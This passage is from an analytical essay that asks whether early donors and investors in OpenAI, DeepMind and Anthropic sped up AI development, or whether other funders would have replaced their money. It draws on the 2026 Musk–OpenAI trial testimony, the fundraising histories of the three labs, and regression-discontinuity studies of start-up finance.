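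Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs while OpenAI looked for other donors, according to a statement OpenAI published in 2024. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors. By mid-January 2018, according to OpenAI, Musk was congratulating them on a successful fundraise. Musk would have made one or two payments in the intervening four months, so OpenAI went without $5 million to $10 million for a short time and then received considerably more.

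Musk's withdrawal is the closest thing we have to an experiment on whether others would replace a lost donor. He had been giving twice as much per year as Open Philanthropy when he stopped abruptly after a quarrel, and others made up the money within months. The $50 million also fits OpenAI's overall figures. If donors other than Musk had given about $16 million by November 2017 and more than $90 million in the end, then at least $74 million came later. Subtracting the $20 million in Open Philanthropy's last two instalments leaves about $54 million.

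OpenAI may not have been able to do the same in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced its grant. In August its program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota, which gave Altman and Brockman a result to show donors in the autumn that they had lacked in the spring. They also spent months on fundraising that they could have spent on the lab. Hoffman and the others gave their money to fill the funding gap that Musk had left, and that gap would have been larger without Open Philanthropy's money.

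It is hard to tell how close OpenAI came to running out of cash. Altman recalled the "extremely short" runway eight and a half years later, when his lawyers wanted the jury to see that Musk had walked away. In notes from November 2017, about seven weeks after Musk's email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI published the notes to defend itself, but Brockman had written them for his own use. The two accounts could both be true if Hoffman had dealt with the emergency by then. Brockman's remark is also about having more money, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have managed on less. But it is evidence against the view that each extra $10 million in 2017 made OpenAI's research noticeably faster.

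The quarrel also casts doubt on Moskovitz's hope that the grant slowed OpenAI down by delaying its for-profit arm. OpenAI's leaders already wanted the arm in the summer of 2017 and nearly accepted Musk's terms. They were held up by a disagreement over control, and OpenAI's finances seem to have had little to do with it. After the talks failed, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to convert OpenAI without Musk. The board approved the for-profit arm only after Musk resigned as a director in February 2018. An extra year of funding from Open Philanthropy can't explain much of that delay.

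Open Philanthropy may have slowed OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure in another way. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on to Musk Altman's account of fundraising. "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit arm and had suggested that he might offer much more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. This is third-hand, and Zilis noted that Holden had made no firm commitment. But if Zilis and Altman reported him correctly, OpenAI's second-largest donor gave its leaders a reason to stay with the nonprofit for a while, though they still set up the for-profit arm.

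Zilis also recorded how much OpenAI's leaders thought they could raise in donations. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could get hundreds of millions of dollars if they made a real effort. Altman, who had more experience raising money, saw a definite path to tens of millions and wasn't sure about more, which turned out to be about right.

### Money that OpenAI turned down

OpenAI could have had more money in the winter of 2017 by merging into Tesla, Musk's car company, as he proposed. It would have had a budget of a billion dollars right away and much more later, according to the timeline in OpenAI (2024). The team did not want to work at Tesla. In his November notes, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever would most prefer a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something of their own.

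In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which they hoped would raise $10 billion. Musk supported the plan but then turned against it because he thought it would make OpenAI lose its credibility. Some of the lab's safety researchers objected too. By then Brockman and Altman had also changed their minds.

They turned to ordinary investors. Brockman told Musk at the end of January that the people he had talked to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He was trying to keep Musk involved, so he may have exaggerated their interest. In March Zilis wrote that four or five large companies were interested in investing to get access to OpenAI's technology, even if their profits were capped at 50 times their investment. She didn't name them, and her information again came from Altman.

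At least some of this interest was real. Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has said that Musk's bid for control led him to make a large investment in OpenAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘He wanted to be CEO’*). Hoffman also invested. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told him later in 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million, according to GeekWire's report from the trial.

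Altman testified that the first sale of shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm kept the company moving but raised far less than it wanted. Under the terms of Microsoft's later investment, Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of what the limited partners, the outside investors in the for-profit arm, had contributed. If the 85 percent counts the whole $1 billion, the other investors had put in about $176 million, roughly a third of what Altman had told Scott he was raising.

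Even so, OpenAI was not in danger by the end of the year. *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, describes the lab that set up the for-profit arm in 2018 as "cash-strapped". But in December 2018, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Altman had some reason to sound confident to Musk, a former backer who had predicted that OpenAI would fail. But the two were on fairly good terms at the time, and Altman sent the email seven months before Microsoft announced its investment.

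### Microsoft's refusal and its billion

Microsoft had already turned OpenAI down once. In August 2017, after the Dota victory, Altman asked Nadella for about $300 million worth of computing to build a team of programs that could beat five professional players. He wrote that OpenAI could pay for some of it "but not that much", according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Jason Zander, who ran Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, replied that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in additional revenue to make sense, Windows Central reported. OpenAI took the project to Google instead.

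Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shared these doubts. In an email discussion that continued into January 2018, he wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead. Harry Shum, the head of Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips. But they worried about losing OpenAI to a competitor. Altman's people had recently been visiting the Seattle area, where Amazon has its headquarters, and Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and produce something important there.

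By mid-2019 Scott had changed his mind. He emailed Nadella and Gates that he had looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training large models and had become "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Gates, who had co-founded Microsoft and still advised it, wanted the company to build its own AI rather than invest in OpenAI. Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to invest because OpenAI's work on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, looked more promising than the alternatives. In a memo to Microsoft's board, Scott added that Microsoft lacked the people to build such a program quickly, and that Azure needed a demanding customer to push its development.

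In exchange for its $1 billion, Microsoft became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing and received a commercial licence to its technology, the power to block major changes to the for-profit arm, and an option to invest a second billion. According to The Indian Express, Nadella testified that Microsoft never thought of its support as a donation and had given OpenAI steep discounts on computing, partly for the marketing benefits. So part of Microsoft's support was discounted computing rather than cash, and much of the cash was likely to return to Microsoft because OpenAI had to use Azure. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected most of the profit to come from that computing business.

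OpenAI received the computing power it needed most. Within six months, OpenAI and Microsoft had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a predecessor of the language models behind ChatGPT.

### Two claims from the witness stand

Under cross-examination, Musk said he had given OpenAI his ideas and reputation as well as his money. The Los Angeles Times reported that he told OpenAI's lawyer, "Without me, it would not exist." The Indian Express reported that he also testified that he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided "all of the initial funding".

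Some of this is overstated. Altman proposed the lab to Musk in a May 2015 email, and Musk himself had put his share of the cash at 70 percent. He also testified that nobody else could have got Nadella on the phone, but Nadella was asking about OpenAI the day after its launch. Even so, Musk has a better case than any other early funder. He provided most of the money for nearly two years, and his guarantee backed everyone else's pledges. Without him, Altman would probably still have started some kind of lab, with a smaller announcement and perhaps with Moskovitz's or Omidyar's help. Whether or not that lab could have attracted the same researchers, it would have started much smaller because it had less money.

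Nadella told the jury he was proud that Microsoft took the risk in 2019 "when no one else was willing to sponsor this fledgling lab". Taken literally, that is false. Musk, Open Philanthropy, Hoffman, Khosla and Amazon had all sponsored OpenAI before Microsoft invested, and in January 2018 Nadella's own executives feared that Amazon would do so again. His claim is more plausible if it means that no one else would have invested a billion dollars. The published emails and testimony show no other company offering that much. The only comparable proposal was Musk's plan to absorb OpenAI into Tesla, which would have ended its independence.

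The jury didn't have to decide between these claims because it found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case on 18 May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have existed without Musk, or whether another company would have paid what Microsoft paid.

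The lawyers came nearest to this question when Steven Molo, representing Musk, suggested to Altman that donors could have paid for everything, noting that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman said he didn't believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. That figure was the current value of the nonprofit's stake in the company, which is a poor guide to what OpenAI needed in 2018. Molo's argument also fits poorly with what Musk told Brockman in November 2017, that donors would "run to the hills" once they heard about the $10 billion.

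### Why the size of the sum matters

Microsoft's $1 billion investment was about 33 times Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. So even if Moskovitz is right that others would have replaced his money, Nadella could still be right that nobody else would have invested $1 billion.

| What OpenAI needed or sought | Size compared with the $30 million grant | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million a year to replace Musk, from late 2017 | Two thirds of the grant, every year | About $50 million from donors |
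| $500 million from investors, 2018 | 17 times | Perhaps $176 million from investors other than Microsoft |
| $1 billion, 2019 | 33 times | The whole sum from Microsoft |

Donors and investors other than Musk, Open Philanthropy and Microsoft gave OpenAI roughly $230 million by the middle of 2019, nearly eight times the grant. Some of them would very likely have given a little more, but the $230 million doesn't prove it. Without the grant, OpenAI would have needed another $30 million from them, and it was already raising less than it wanted. The best evidence that investors had more to give is Brockman's report that they had a large appetite for investing, but they could invest only once OpenAI had something to sell them.

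OpenAI also needed some instalments more than others. If Open Philanthropy paid every spring, the 2019 money arrived when OpenAI already had enough for nearly two years, and probably changed very little. The 2018 payment came shortly after a successful fundraise and some months before the investors arrived. OpenAI would have missed that money, but would probably have replaced part of it later, perhaps hiring more slowly until the share sale.

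The remaining $10 million dates from 2017, when OpenAI had hardly any other donors, so the natural replacement was Musk. He had promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, and as late as July he told Brockman to do what was needed about buying chips. He would probably have paid the extra $10 million, at least until September.

But if Musk had replaced the grant, his money would have come on worse terms. On the rough figures above, he would have provided almost 90 percent of OpenAI's cash, instead of 70 percent, by the time he demanded control of the for-profit arm. Sutskever and Brockman nearly gave in even with the grant. With no other large donor, they might have accepted, or later agreed to join Tesla, which would have given OpenAI a billion-dollar budget about a year and a half before Microsoft provided one. So the grant may have slowed OpenAI's spending by helping it stay independent.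 Nobody can say how likely this was, and a lab under Musk might have lost the researchers who made it worth funding. Still, this is a more concrete reason than Moskovitz's to think that the grant slowed OpenAI down.

The billion is different because Microsoft was unsure about investing. Its executives had refused a smaller request in 2017, Gates still opposed the investment in 2019, and the decision depended on two men who had become convinced by OpenAI's language models and alarmed by Google. If they had said no, Amazon might have invested instead, or some of Zilis's four or five companies might have jointly invested a smaller amount. OpenAI had enough cash to last until about the end of 2020, but while it waited for funding it would also have had to wait for the supercomputer. For an investment of this size, it seems likely that other funders would have replaced only part of the money or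 replaced it late. In that case, GPT-3 would have come later or been smaller.

The earlier donors can be blamed for this only if their money contributed to Microsoft's decision, and the published correspondence contains little evidence that it did. Sutskever's reports to Musk from the summer of 2017 are mainly about Dota, robots and the computing they required, so an extra $10 million would most likely have gone to those projects. Microsoft's executives weren't impressed by Dota. They changed their minds two years later because of the language models, and none of the emails links that work to a particular donor. Early gifts did pay the salaries of the people who did it, but money from any other source could have paid them too.

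The last point holds for a single donor, but not if all the donors who were worried about AI had held back. Musk, who feared what AI might become in Google's hands, and Open Philanthropy had together provided nearly nine tenths of OpenAI's cash by November 2017. Without their money, OpenAI would have had about $6 million and Amazon's discounted computing, against the roughly $40 million it spent in its first two years. Hoffman might have given earlier, and Altman could have started with a company and looked for investors. But he would have had no Dota victory or billion-dollar announcement to show them, at a time when even Microsoft, which admired OpenAI's publicity, wouldn't pay full price for its research.

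## Whether others would have paid for DeepMind and Anthropic

By the time Altman and Brockman had to replace Musk's money, many rich people and several large companies took AI seriously. DeepMind's founders sought funding in 2010, when most investors thought the field was a dead end. Anthropic's founders did so in 2021, a year after GPT-3 had shown how well a language model could write. An early funder should be harder to replace when few others believe in the technology, so we expect early money to have mattered more to DeepMind than to Anthropic.

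### One minute with Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer, had just finished a doctorate in neuroscience when he met Shane Legg, who had written his dissertation on machine superintelligence. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's brother who had helped start a telephone counselling service. In his 2026 biography of Hassabis, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby describes how they funded the company.

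Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer already warning about that prospect, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, according to an online *Book Review* of the biography.

The software engineer Tian Pan describes the meeting in *The Infinity Machine*, a long summary with the same title as the book. Thiel was hosting the summit at his California house in August 2010, and Hassabis got about a minute with him. Hassabis had read that Thiel played chess as a boy, so he talked about chess instead of his business plan. He said the game was rich because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel invited him to a proper meeting and within months had invested £1.4 million.

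Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, joined DeepMind's board and seems to have mattered as much as Thiel. Most venture firms drop a deal if a few partners object, as Mallaby explained in an interview that Shortform's *#870* summarises, but Founders Fund let a single partner back a company the others disliked. Nosek believed in DeepMind and flew to London for its board meetings when investors saw even the company's location as a drawback.

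If Thiel had said no, few other professional investors would have considered the company. But £1.4 million is not much money, and Hassabis needed only one rich person to agree. Suppose he could have found ten others, each with an independent one in ten chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one would have agreed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an early funder can have a large existence effect even when replacement is more likely than not. Musk, Tallinn and a Hong Kong fund did invest in DeepMind, but Tallinn and the fund did so after Thiel had backed it, so we can't tell from their investments whether they would have gone first.

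### The round that shrank

DeepMind's founders later tried to raise $65 million in a series C round, with Founders Fund as the lead investor. A lead investor negotiates the price and usually puts in a large part of the money. Other investors then join on the same terms. Nosek phoned to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead. DeepMind then had about fifty researchers, no product and no revenue.

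Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, who ran Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. She had wanted more than the $2.5 million in shares that DeepMind first offered her, and she now invested $13.6 million. Founders Fund put in $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million, according to Pan.

Chau's investment is a rare documented case of one funder replacing another at DeepMind. She had wanted to invest more while Founders Fund was filling the round, and did so when its partners stepped back. But her extra $11.1 million covered only about a fifth of the shortfall, and DeepMind had to do without the other $40 million.

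Accounts differ on why Founders Fund lost interest. In Pan's summary, the partners worried about a company with no plan to earn money, because a venture fund normally has about ten years to sell its shares and pay back its investors. *Book review*, a second online review of the biography, reports that Thiel had given up on investing more by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre to call DeepMind "too mainstream" in 2012.

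If Thiel thought DeepMind was too popular, other investors should have been easy to find. If his partners objected to the lack of revenue, most other venture firms would have objected too. The size of the round fits the second explanation better. DeepMind raised less than two fifths of what it wanted, and a company with plenty of willing investors wouldn't settle for that. But Hassabis may also have insisted on a price that only a few believers would pay.

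It isn't clear how much cash DeepMind had left when it began talking to Google. Pan describes cash as running low and thinks Hassabis had at most a few months to choose a buyer, but gives no bank balance. As a rough estimate, if each of the fifty researchers cost $300,000 a year, including computers and office space, DeepMind was spending $15 million a year, and the $25 million round would have lasted twenty months. That is longer than Pan suggests. DeepMind may have spent more per researcher, or its founders may have felt pressed because they wanted to hire many more people. DeepMind was probably not about to run out of money to pay its staff.

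### Google, Facebook and Musk

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told Hassabis that building enough computing power for general AI would take most of a career, and that Google had already built it. Hassabis wasn't keen to join Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising, according to *Book review*. He also knew that Google would be a parent company with plenty of cash, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's biography.

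Facebook also offered to buy DeepMind, at a lower share price but with large bonuses for the founders, which may be why Hassabis later said that Facebook had offered more money. He had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg and steered the conversation from AI to virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg seemed equally excited about all three, and Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more important AI would be.

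Musk told Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI, and he worked with Nosek on a rival bid. According to Pan, it never reached DeepMind's board as a formal offer. *Book review* treats it as a bid that Hassabis turned down, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing and it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel.

Google's negotiator first valued DeepMind at about $10 million for each of its thirty to forty core researchers, or $300 million to $400 million. In January 2014 Google paid a reported $650 million, ten times the amount DeepMind had tried and failed to raise from investors. Neither Google nor Facebook would have needed to sell its shares within ten years, and both could use the researchers straight away. By then DeepMind had also produced its first famous result, a program that learned to play several Atari games using only the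 pixels on the screen and the score.

Large companies were therefore very willing to pay for DeepMind by the end of 2013, provided they could own it. In the interview that Shortform summarises, Mallaby and his host estimated that Google spent about $10 billion on DeepMind's research over a decade. That averages about $1 billion a year, or forty times the series C round.

Moskovitz imagined something similar for OpenAI, where a shortage of patient money would have driven the lab to a richer backer sooner. If Founders Fund had led a $65 million round, Hassabis could have put off the sale for a year or two, so its partners may have sped DeepMind up by refusing. However, Hassabis wanted Google's computers as well as its money, so he might have sold anyway. The argument also applies only to the last round, because without the funding it received from 2010 onward, DeepMind would have had no Atari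 program to sell.

### Anthropic's first round

Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, and he led Anthropic's $124 million series A round in 2021, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Anthropic's announcement of the round also named Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and a few others, but didn't give the amount each had invested.

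Tallinn has said that Anthropic's founders could have set up the company just as easily without him and Moskovitz. He thinks they could have raised the same amount, perhaps at a higher valuation. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. In his view, Amodei and his co-founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. A critic who had expected Anthropic to struggle without the two men changed his mind, accepting that venture investors were already interested enough a year before ChatGPT for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars.

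Other start-ups' fundraising at the time gives this claim some support. Cohere, a language-model company founded by former Google researchers, announced a $125 million round in February 2022, led by a large investment firm. Two months later Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice president, announced $65 million from venture investors. Anthropic had a stronger team than either, since several of its founders had built GPT-3, so it could probably have raised $124 million from venture firms.

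But the venture firms that passed on Anthropic were judging a company whose founders wanted to do safety research and were in no hurry to sell anything. The same founders might have raised the money easily by promising a product by 2022, but their investors would then have expected them to deliver it. Tallinn said in 2023 that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to address safety concerns. If it had promised venture investors a product, it might have released Claude sooner. As with OpenAI, other investors may have been able to provide the same amount but unwilling to accept the same terms.

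### FTX and the cloud companies

Anthropic's second round, announced in April 2022, was much larger at $580 million, of which $500 million came from FTX. When a forum post listed Bankman-Fried among Anthropic's first investors, Tallinn corrected it, pointing out that FTX invested after the company was well under way. Anthropic named no venture firm among the participants when it announced the round.

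FTX would have been much harder to replace than Tallinn. Its purchase was four times the size of Cohere's round, and in spring 2022 few investors were paying that much for a language-model company with no product. FTX's shares also carried no votes, so Anthropic gave up very little control for the money.

The gap might not have lasted long, though. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors rushed to fund language models. Semafor reported in the spring of 2023 that Google had recently invested $300 million in Anthropic. Spark Capital, a venture firm, led a $450 million round in May. Amazon announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion, and Google agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon and Google both rent out computing power, so Anthropic was likely to spend much of their money on their services, as OpenAI did with Microsoft's.

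If nobody had replaced FTX's $500 million in 2022, Anthropic would therefore have gone without that money for about a year. It would have rented fewer chips and trained its models later or made them smaller. Anthropic held Claude back for a while after it was ready, so training it a few months later might have delayed its release by less than that. The one-year estimate also assumes that Google would still have invested if Anthropic had fewer results to show.

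Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is much less optimistic about other sources of funding. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed why Nvidia had not invested early in the labs that bought its chips, though it had the cash. "What they were trying to do couldn't have been done through VCs [venture capitalists]," he said of OpenAI and Anthropic, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Nvidia CEO makes surprising admission on OpenAI and Anthropic*. According to the interview notes in *YouTube Research* (2026), he said a venture capitalist would never put $5 billion to $10 billion into an AI lab in the hope that it would turn out to be Anthropic. He said it was his mistake not to have understood that the labs "really had no other options".

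Huang and Tallinn could both be right, because Huang was talking about sums 40 to 80 times as large as the first round. Venture firms could have been willing to supply $124 million in 2021 even if they were unable to supply $5 billion two years later. Huang also had an interest in giving this account, because it makes Nvidia's later investments in its own customers look necessary.

If Huang is right, Amazon and Google were the funders Anthropic would have found hardest to replace, and neither had any particular fear of AI. Tallinn's claim that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds is plausible for the money needed to start a lab. But only a handful of companies could pay to keep a lab at the frontier, and Huang says Nvidia didn't yet see a reason to.

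### "Money that doesn't care"

Tallinn, who had put more than $100 million into more than a hundred start-ups, explained his reason for investing to Semafor in 2023: "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care." If a lab is going to fill its round anyway, an investor who worries about AI can take a place that would otherwise go to someone who only wants a return. The lab raises the same amount, and the worried investor gets some influence and a share of the profits. If the lab would not have filled its round, the investment makes the lab bigger. So Tallinn's policy and his defence against the charge of speeding up AI both depend on other investors being willing to fund the lab without him.

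He recalled thinking when he invested that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation". By 2023 he said of his approach that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had refused to sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded, asking for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research. He complained that people at the labs were concerned in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the problem.

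That verdict is about influence and doesn't settle the question of speed. Tallinn's money could have failed to make the labs more careful without changing when they produced anything. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than the other labs. In April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, was a first serious counterexample to the view that labs won't restrain themselves. He said he'd had no direct part in that decision and couldn't make a company do something it didn't want to.

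Critics asked Tallinn why he invested in a technology he feared. He replied that they were wrong to suggest that AI would have come much more slowly without him. He added that the amount he gives away depends on how rich he is, and that AI safety needs his donations most if AI progresses quickly. Shares in an AI lab work a little like insurance, because they gain value when the lab does well, which is also when he expects the danger to grow. One critic noted that Tallinn's grants through one funding programme had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said that those figures left out about half of his giving.

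Tallinn's insurance pays out only if he can sell his shares in time. He admitted that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI is very close, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. Moskovitz faces similar questions, since he also invested in a lab that he now says should slow down.

### If like-minded funders decide alike

Tallinn conceded that his critics' complaint is fair from the perspective of functional decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who uses the same reasoning. Under this theory, if several investors reason the same way, each should compare a world in which they all invest with one in which none of them does.

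Suppose five worried investors each put $20 million into a round, and if any one of them had declined, the other four would have made up the difference. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have raised just as much without him. But if all five decline for that reason, the lab is $100 million short. The group's effect could therefore be large even though each investor's individual effect is zero.

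Tallinn said he uses the theory's name loosely, to mean thinking about policies for people in a similar position rather than about single acts. He said his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety is in line with what Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute do. He contrasted this with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

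Dai objected to being used as an example of this, saying he is too confused about how to apply functional decision theory to use it in practice. He had declined mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also feared that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. His best guess is that human decisions are hardly connected in the way the theory requires, because people differ too much in their values, risk tolerance and views about AI. He suspects that, for a typical decision, the group that decides alike contains little more than copies of oneself.

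Dai's refusal to invest is some evidence that he is right. He and Tallinn had read many of the same authors and both feared advanced AI, yet only Tallinn invested. But their choices could be related even if they don't think identically, and another participant in the discussion argued that the theory should allow for partial connections.

The critics can make their case without functional decision theory. They can ask what the worried funders did as a group, just as one might ask whether a country's drivers cause traffic jams even though no single driver does. Ordinary influence also connects these investors. Karnofsky reportedly advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic, and Tallinn talked it over before investing with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who helped to develop functional decision theory. If these advisers had opposed the investment strongly enough, several investors might have stayed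 away together. Tallinn also led the first round, so the others might have left if he had. DeepMind's series C, for example, fell apart when its lead investor withdrew.

Nobody has published how much of Anthropic's first round came from worried funders, so we can only try different shares. If they had all declined, Anthropic would have been $62 million short if their share was half, and $112 million short if it was nine tenths. Judging by Cohere's round, venture firms could have covered either amount, although the founders might have needed some months to find a new lead investor and agree to terms they disliked.

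Bankman-Fried may also belong in the group. Like Moskovitz, he had ties to effective altruism, though he may have been as interested in the return. Without him and the rest of the group, Anthropic would have had to find $562 million to $612 million elsewhere before ChatGPT. If venture firms had supplied $300 million, which is one reading of "a few hundred million", the company would still have lacked about half of the money until 2023. The defence at Anthropic is therefore fairly strong for Tallinn alone and for the first round, but a good deal weaker for all the worried funders over both rounds.

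If everyone worried about AI had refused to help DeepMind, it would have lost little money. Thiel was looking for an unfashionable bet, and neither Nosek nor Chau seems to have invested out of fear. Tallinn's fund ended up with about 1 percent of the company, and Musk put in $5 million, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. But DeepMind might also have lost its introduction to Thiel, which Yudkowsky made at a conference for people who took superintelligence seriously. That introduction could have mattered more than Tallinn's and Musk's money.

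### Where the money would have gone instead

Some of the money given to Anthropic might otherwise have gone to another AI project, though critics of the early funders usually assume that every dollar was an extra dollar for AI. One participant in a forum debate about Anthropic suggested that its venture investors would otherwise have backed AI start-ups that didn't care about safety, and that Google would have spent its money on its own models. Another doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

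The size of this effect depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the share of a dollar that would otherwise have paid for AI development somewhere else, and let *r* be how much a dollar there would have advanced AI compared with a dollar at Anthropic. The net addition from each dollar given to Anthropic is then

1 − *s* × *r*.

If Google would otherwise have spent half of its $300 million on its own AI research, and that research would have been 80 percent as productive as Anthropic's, the net addition is 60 cents per dollar, or $180 million in all. If Google would have spent all of it on equally productive research, the net addition is zero, and if that research would have been more productive, investing in Anthropic slowed the field down. Nobody has measured how much Google would have spent on its own research or how productive that research would have been. The participant who made the suggestion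 about Google conceded that the typical alternative start-up would plausibly have advanced AI less than Anthropic did, which would put *r* below one for the venture money.

This argument is much stronger for Google and the venture firms than for Tallinn and Moskovitz. If the two men hadn't bought shares in Anthropic, they probably wouldn't have put all the money into another frontier lab. Both give large sums to AI safety, so *s* was probably lower for their money than for Google's. It wasn't necessarily zero, since Tallinn has invested in many start-ups.

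If venture firms were ready to fund Anthropic's first round and Tallinn took their place, the firms still had that money to invest. They would have put some of it into companies outside AI, but probably some into Anthropic's competitors. Suppose Tallinn and his fellow investors displaced $100 million and a fifth of it went to other AI companies. AI development then received $20 million more than it would have without them, even though Anthropic's budget was the same.

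## What studies of start-up finance show about early money

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017 or Thiel's investment in 2010. The effect of funding is easier to estimate for ordinary start-ups, because hundreds of small companies apply to the same funder and some only just miss out. How those companies fare gives economists a fair idea of what would have happened to the winners without the money.

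### Comparing near misses

Simply comparing funded and unfunded companies would be misleading, because funders pick the companies they expect to do well. Economists address this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above and just below the funding cutoff. If a funder ranks ten applicants and has money for two, the first and the tenth may differ a great deal, but the second and the third probably differ very little. If, across hundreds of such competitions, the companies just above the cutoff later do much better than those just below it, the money is the most likely reason.

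The method works only if the applicants on either side of the line were alike beforehand and nobody moved the line to include a favoured applicant. It also measures the effect of money only on companies near the line. An applicant that every funder would have ranked first may need the money less.

### What happens to start-ups that miss out

Angel investors are wealthy people who put their own money into young companies, often in groups. In *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (2011), Kerr, Lerner and Schoar studied companies that had pitched to two American angel groups between 2001 and 2006. One group, Tech Coast Angels, recorded how many members were interested in each company. It funded 17 percent of the companies that interested 15 to 19 members, but 38 percent of those that interested 20 to 24, so the economists set a cutoff at 20. They set the cutoff for the other group, CommonAngels,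 at the point where a fifth of the members present gave a pitch at least 90 percent of the top score. In total, 130 companies were fairly close to one cutoff or the other.

| Outcome by December 2010 | 55 companies above the line | 75 companies below the line | 59 companies the groups funded | 71 companies they did not fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in business, or sold successfully | 78% | 56% | 76% | 56% |
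| Held a US patent | 36% | 17% | 34% | 18% |
| Average number of employees (counting at most 100) | 34 | 20 | 37 | 17 |
| Had raised any venture financing, including from the angel groups | 71% | 55% | 100% | 30% |

The survival gap of 22 percentage points is probably too large for the money alone to explain. About 64 percent of the companies above the line got money from their angel group, compared with about 32 percent of those below it. For that difference in funding to produce the whole survival gap, the money would have had to raise a company's chance of surviving by about 70 points, which is hard to believe. With only 130 companies, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 38 points. Kerr and colleagues relied on this comparison only for the direction of the effect.

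Kerr and colleagues found no clear gap in later fundraising. Not counting the angel round itself, companies above the line were 7 percentage points more likely to raise money, or 3 points less likely after adjusting for industry, year and angel group. The sample is too small to rule out a fairly large difference in either direction. They speculated that the angels' advice and contacts had helped the companies more than their cash did.

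The unfunded companies are the most useful for judging whether other investors would have replaced the early money. Only 21 of the 71 had raised venture money by the end of 2010, at least four years after their pitch. Yet 40 survived, so at least 19 did so without venture money. More than half of the Tech Coast companies near the cutoff already had some revenue when they pitched, unlike a new AI lab.

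The 30 percent who found other money are still a poor guide to how often other investors step in. Kerr and colleagues left out companies that had withdrawn their requests, mostly because a venture firm had funded them. The study therefore omits the start-ups whose angel money would have been easiest to replace.

### A small grant that brought in other money

The US Department of Energy gives small firms grants of about $150,000 to test new technology. Its officials rank roughly ten applicants in each competition, and a separate office then decides how many get the money, usually one or two. The officials don't know that number when they rank the applicants, so the competitions suit the cut-off design well. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, used data on 7,436 firms that had applied since 1983, with rankings from 1995 onwards.

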